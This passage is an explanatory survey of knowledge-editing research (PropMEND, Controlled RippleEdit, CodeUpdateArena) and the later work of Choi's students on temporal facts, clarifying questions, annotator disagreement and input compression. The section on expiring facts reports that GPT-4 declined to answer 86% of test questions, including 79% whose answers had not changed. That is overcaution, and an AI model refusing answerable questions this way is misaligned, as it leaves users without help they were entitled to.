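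The worked examples also lowered two models' first-attempt scores on HumanEval, a general programming test. DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 fell from 67.1% to 37.3%, and CodeLlama fell from 39.8% to 17.0%. DeepSeek-Coder v1 rose slightly, from 49.3% to 52.5%, and Liu and colleagues left the reason for this difference to future work.

They did not run ROME, MEMIT or MEND. A change to a function doesn't fit the format that ROME and MEMIT need. MEND suits answers of a few words, but the reference solutions average about 175 tokens.

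In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues, most of them at the University of North Carolina, used the group's CodeUpdateArena data to test CoRSA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model's parameters. CoRSA raises the probability of the new answer, lowers that of the old one, and looks for parameter values that later updates are less likely to disrupt. On CodeUpdateArena, it beat F-Learning, which makes a model forget old information before learning the new, by 3.16 points with one attempt and 5.48 with five.

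### PropMEND

Worked examples help, but someone has to write them for every new fact. Liu, Durrett and Choi looked for a way to pay that cost once, in advance. Their method, *PropMEND*, keeps MEND's hypernetwork and changes what it learns to do. Each round of its training has three steps:

1. The inner step computes the gradient for a plain sentence f, such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK". MEND needed a question and its answer.
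2. The hypernetwork transforms this gradient, and the result changes the model's parameters from W to W̃.
3. The outer step puts propagation questions to the updated model, such as what year the prime minister of the UK was born (1962). It then adjusts the hypernetwork to make the right answers more probable. MEND asked only for the injected answer in response to a paraphrase.

With P propagation questions qᵢ and answers aᵢ, and an unrelated input x, the outer loss is

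L = −(c/P) Σ log p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ) + KL(p_W(· | x) ‖ p_W̃(· | x)).

The first term rewards propagation, the second penalises changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text, and c sets the balance between them. Once the hypernetwork is trained, an edit needs only the new sentence.

Liu, Durrett and Choi trained the hypernetwork on 3,686 examples from RippleEdits and tested it on 500 others, using a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. They separated questions whose answer appears in the injected sentence from those whose answer does not, the same distinction that Onoe and colleagues had drawn with ECBD-Easy. The scores are percentages of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct:

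| | Answer in the edit | Answer not in the edit | Answers that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |
| Fact prepended | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |

(The last column leaves out a small group of questions whose answers appear in the edit.)

Fine-tuning and MEND improved answers only where the model could repeat words from the edit. PropMEND matched prepending on the harder questions, but answered only 22.4% of them correctly. The improvement in the last column is odd, because the edit shouldn't affect those answers. The hypernetwork may have learned something about how to answer RippleEdits questions in general. If so, that may also explain part of the rise from 9.2% to 22.4%.

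### Controlled RippleEdit

Liu, Durrett and Choi criticized RippleEdits because many of its answers can be copied from the edit, including all of those for Compositionality II and subject aliasing. A model can therefore do well by producing the new name whenever the subject comes up. They also objected that many questions concern obscure entities. If a model can't name Keir Starmer's siblings, it can't name the prime minister's siblings either, however well the edit has propagated. Cohen and colleagues had filtered out such questions, but Liu, Durrett and Choi dropped the filter so that every method would face the same test, which brought those questions back.

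In response, they built a new dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, in which an invented person or company is linked to three well-known things. In one example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model must then name the currency of the country where he was born. The answer, the US dollar, isn't in the story, but almost any model can supply it once it has identified the country. The dataset draws on 189 real entities and 38 relations, such as a country's capital or language.

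They ran it on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, after extra training on 500 questions about these entities and relations. The unedited model got about 90% of the direct questions right, such as "What is the currency of the U.S.?", so background knowledge was rarely the obstacle. In the results below, "new" means absent from the hypernetwork's training, not unknown to the model:

| Accuracy (%) | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
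|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| Fact prepended | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

On familiar material, PropMEND did as well as prepending. When both the entities and the relations were new, PropMEND fell to 17.7%, while prepending still reached 51.9%. The new material was somewhat harder for both methods, but that explains only a small part of PropMEND's drop. Its gain over the unedited model was about a fifth of prepending's.

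More training did not fix this. Training on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000, with a hypernetwork of 3.4 billion parameters (more than twice the size of the model it was editing), raised accuracy on familiar material to 98.5%. Accuracy stayed at 17.8% when both the entities and the relations were new. The hypernetwork seems to learn how to transfer particular kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, to a new name, but much less about propagation in general.

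The propagation questions in PropMEND's outer step were still essential to the results it achieved. When Liu, Durrett and Choi replaced them with paraphrases in a version that edits fewer layers, accuracy on familiar material fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. They tested only short answers and one edit at a time. In early trials with longer answers, PropMEND tended to make the model's writing worse.

### Prepending can fail too

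The group has used prepending as its baseline since 2022, but prepended text is easier for a model to use in some tests than in others. Hurricane Ida and Adam Jacobson were new to the models, so the text did not conflict with an old answer. Feng and colleagues studied cases where there is an old answer to conflict with. They broke 1,500 problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics into the facts needed to solve them, and asked each model about every fact ten times to find which ones it lacked. Then they supplied the missing facts and set the full problem.

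Supplying the correct facts helped surprisingly little, and some models did worse with them than without. Performance also fell as the number of supplied facts grew. Sometimes the models didn't use the new facts, and sometimes they used them but still reasoned badly. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o4-mini, and newer systems have since overtaken them all. But the result still matters when edits are judged against prepending, because an edit that works equally well may still leave a model reasoning badly when the new fact contradicts an old one.

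## What did the students go on to research?

Yasumasa Onoe led the 2022 paper on ECBD and the 2023 paper on edited models. Michael J.Q. Zhang co-authored both, as well as the paper on context distillation, which Shankar Padmanabhan led. Zeyu Leo Liu, who led CodeUpdateArena and PropMEND, kept working on editing, while Onoe moved to research on images and Zhang to research on questions that a model shouldn't simply answer.

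### Onoe: from common sense to images

Onoe was interested in what models infer about entities before the editing papers. *CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models can combine a fact about an entity with common sense. One of its test claims is "Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick". Judging it true requires knowing that Potter flies well and that people who are good at something can usually teach it. The group's later *Dracula* example requires the same kind of inference, but from a fact introduced by an edit.

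For CREAK, 684 crowdworkers wrote roughly 13,000 true or false claims about 2,700 entities. They were given little more than each entity's name, so they had no article to copy from. Onoe and colleagues checked 100 claims and judged that 54% needed both a specific fact and common sense, 28% mainly common sense, and 18% only a fact.

After training on 10,000 claims, a three-billion-parameter version of T5 judged 85.6% of the development set correctly, the best result for a model that didn't look anything up. The researchers themselves averaged 96.3% on 100 claims. The gap between T5 and people was wider on a "contrast set" of 200 claims, in which small changes of wording turn a true claim into a false one. T5 scored 70.0% on this set, and people scored 92.2%.

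A smaller model, RoBERTa, scored 80.6% on the full claims and 69.2% when the researchers deleted the entities from them. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 51.6%, so a model could judge many claims correctly without knowing which entities they were about. CREAK is still in use, and *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025), a study of premise verification, uses it as one of its datasets.

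Onoe left for Google AI in 2023, according to Choi's CV. Google Research's page *Yasumasa Onoe* lists three publications, all about images. One of them, on Imagen Editor, is about changing part of a picture to match a written description and is unrelated to knowledge editing.

The other two are datasets of image descriptions. One is *DOCCI* (2024), by joint first authors Onoe and Sunayana Rane and their colleagues. It pairs about 15,000 photographs with descriptions that average 136 words, compared with about 11 in the widely used COCO captions. Co-author Jason Baldridge and his family took the photographs, often in groups that differ only in a detail, such as the number of apples on a table. These groups apply the idea of CREAK's contrast set to pictures. Annotators who read a description and chose among five similar photographs picked the right one 97.1% of the time.

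Roopal Garg led the other dataset, *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024), which followed Onoe's DOCCI within about a month. Onoe is the sixth of its ten authors. Annotators corrected and extended a model's draft description, then revised one another's versions. The team also redescribed 100 of DOCCI's photographs this way. Raters found the new description more specific in 87% of cases and DOCCI's more specific in 5%.

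### Zhang: facts that expire

Zhang and Choi (2023) posted *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* in May 2023, the same month the group posted its tests of edited models. They pointed out that editing doesn't solve the problem of noticing when a fact has changed, which has to happen before anyone can edit it. They proposed that a system estimate how long each fact is likely to stay true and lower its confidence in its answer once that time has probably passed.

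They trained a small language model to make these estimates, using dated facts from Wikidata and news sentences that mention a length of time, such as a footballer's 12-month contract. If m is the time between the system's training and the user's question, and d is the predicted duration of the fact, then

new confidence = old confidence × P(d ≥ m).

A question about LeBron James's team should therefore lose a lot of confidence after three years, because basketball players often change teams.

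The method can't correct an outdated answer, but it can warn the user. Zhang and Choi tested it on 322 questions from SituatedQA. The answers to about half of them changed between 2018 and 2021. They mainly measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. The error fell from 0.265 to 0.131 for T5, and from 0.433 to 0.235 for a system that reads Wikipedia passages from 2018. These are reductions of 51% and 46%, whereas Zhang and Choi state 50–60%.

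Much of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. When the researchers lowered confidence in every answer by the same amount, set to match the method's average reduction, the errors fell to 0.180 and 0.259. Information about which facts change quickly therefore helped T5 noticeably and the other system only slightly.

The estimates also helped decide when to look something up. A combined system used T5's answer unless the fact had probably expired, in which case it searched a 2021 edition of Wikipedia. It searched for fewer than half of the questions and got 20.5% right, compared with 19.6% for searching every time. GPT-4 declined to answer too often, doing so for 86% of the questions, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed.

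### Teaching a model to ask

A correct and current answer doesn't help if the user meant a different question. Someone who asks about "football", for example, may mean either of two games. Chatbots usually pick one meaning and answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that chatbots do this because of how developers train them. Annotators compare two replies and mark the better one without seeing the rest of the conversation. A complete answer looks better than a question at that point, because the question becomes useful only after the user has replied.

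Zhang and colleagues therefore judged each clarifying question by what happened next. They simulated the rest of the conversation as follows:

1. They take a question to which annotators have given several answers. Each answer represents a simulated user who expects it.
2. The model they are training writes six possible clarifying questions.
3. A second model plays each user. It sees the original question, the clarifying question and the answer that this user expects, and it writes the user's reply.
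4. A third model reads the exchange and gives a final answer.
5. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who receive the answer they expected. With k users, expected answers yᵢ and final answers ŷᵢ, this is (1/k) Σ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ), where EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.
6. Further training makes the higher-scoring questions more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable.

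Suppose two users expect one answer and two expect another. A direct answer can satisfy only two of them, but a good clarifying question can satisfy all four. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could choose between asking and answering. They scored its direct answers the same way and preferred them in a tie, so the model would not ask needlessly.

They tested the models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of search queries with annotations for ambiguity. Of these, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. GPT-4 played the users in the test. The scores are F1, which rises when a system gives more of the expected answers and falls when it gives wrong ones:

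| | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained only on examples from GPT-4 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by a standard reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The reward model in the table, a network that predicts which reply people would prefer, was trained on over 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Ranking the same candidate questions by their simulated outcomes scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher. Part of that advantage may come from using the expected answers to this type of question, which a general-purpose reward model doesn't have.

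The simulation may also make asking clarifying questions look more useful than it is. Llama 2 improved from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with only one annotated answer, a larger gain than on the ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that clarification can help a model find the right answer even when the original question is unambiguous. But their simulated users know the answer before they reply, which real users usually don't. The researchers counted any reply containing the answer as a failure, but a reply could still have hinted at it.

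Deciding when to ask proved harder than asking well. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask answered 44% of questions directly and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the same proportion was chosen at random. It did better at recognising unambiguous questions that it could answer correctly, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4% for random choice.

### When annotators disagree

Another weakness of the usual training data is that annotators often disagree about which reply is better. Developers commonly take a majority vote and treat the minority as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets and found that annotators disagreed about 39% of the 10,000 pairs of replies in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2.

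Their main finding is that most of this disagreement is not error. In the samples of disputed pairs they read, over three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a request that left the task open. For example, one annotator wants 50 words on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, and another wants 350. Mistakes in the replies contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

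Automatic judges are language models that compare other models' replies. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner about as often when people disagreed about a pair of replies (73.8%) as when they agreed (73.1%). In another test, on requests open to several readings, a judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10 and replies covering several readings 8.48. A model that has learned to ask clarifying questions, as in Zhang's other paper from the same month, could therefore score lower for doing so.

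As a remedy, they trained reward models to predict a range of opinions instead of one score. On HelpSteer2, the best of these scored 0.648 at identifying pairs that strongly divided annotators, where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary reward models scored about 0.48. Zhang's CV lists spring 2026 as the end of his doctorate, and his 2025 publications include further work on automatic judges and on user feedback.

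### Xu: long answers and shorter inputs

Fangyuan Xu has studied under Choi since 2022, first in Texas and then, from January 2025, at New York University. She researches paragraph-length answers and the information that a model receives in its input. As of January 2026, her CV listed no papers on knowledge editing, and she expected to complete her doctorate that year.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked experts in seven fields to compare long answers. They found that no existing automatic measure predicted which answers the experts preferred. The following year, Xu, Lo and colleagues built a dataset called KIWI by having experts instruct three leading models to revise answers to research questions, using a set of scientific papers. In 1,260 exchanges, all three models had trouble working new information into an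 existing answer.

Her best-known work related to the group's earlier question is a method for shortening the input. Many systems look up documents and put them before the user's question, so the model has to process hundreds of extra words. In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) built two versions of a compressor, a smaller model that reads the documents first and passes on only what is useful.

The first compressor selects sentences. To train it, Xu and colleagues put each candidate sentence before the input in turn and measured how probable the correct output became. The compressor learned to favour the sentence that raised that probability most. The second compressor writes a summary, and was trained on summaries by GPT-3.5. Where a summary made the main model's predictions worse, the researchers replaced it with an empty text, so the compressor also learned when to add nothing.

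They measured how well three models predicted Wikipedia text, with the following perplexities:

| Text added to the input | Tokens added | GPT-2 (117M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | GPT-J (6B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.84 | 19.89 | 11.44 |
| Best-matching document | 141 | 32.90 | 17.86 | 10.57 |
| Selected sentence | 31 | 33.67 | 18.19 | 10.73 |
| Written summary | 15 | 33.64 | 18.09 | 10.66 |

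The summary was about a tenth as long as the document and kept 85% to 90% of its benefit. The compressors had trained only with GPT-2, but they also helped the larger models. Giving GPT-2 five documents instead of one made its predictions worse, raising its perplexity to 35.53. For question answering, Xu and colleagues report that their best compressor cut the documents to 5% to 10% of their length, with a relative performance loss of less than 10%.

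The compressor has to read the full documents, so the method saves computation only when the main model is much larger. The summarising version has 775 million parameters, over six times as many as the GPT-2 model in the table but far fewer than the 20 billion in the model that answered the questions.

In their 2023 editing work, Onoe and colleagues rejected prepending as a full solution because it adds computation to every query and scales poorly to many new entities. RECOMP reduces the added computation, but connecting it to that objection is an interpretation, because Xu and colleagues present the method as an improvement to document retrieval, not as an alternative to editing. The reduction would also be small for a definition sentence, which is already short. The empty summaries may matter more, because the 2023 experiments had shown that an irrelevant definition could make predictions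 much worse.

Xu next studied how language models could generate long outputs faster. A model stores a record of each earlier token in the KV cache and uses these records to generate each new token. Some methods save time by discarding most of the records at the start, but the model may need them later. Xu developed *RefreshKV* (2024) with Tanya Goyal and Choi. It uses a small selection of the records most of the time and periodically returns to the full cache to choose a new selection. It ran about as fast as the discarding methods and did better on tasks with long outputs, but it saves no memory because it keeps the full cache.

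During a placement at Google in 2025, she worked on systems that answer difficult questions by searching many documents. Training them requires hard questions with known answers, which are expensive for people to write. In *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote the questions and another tried to answer them by searching. The first model then used the results to revise its questions until they were correct and hard enough. Training on these questions improved search systems' scores on standard tests by up to 23% in relative terms.
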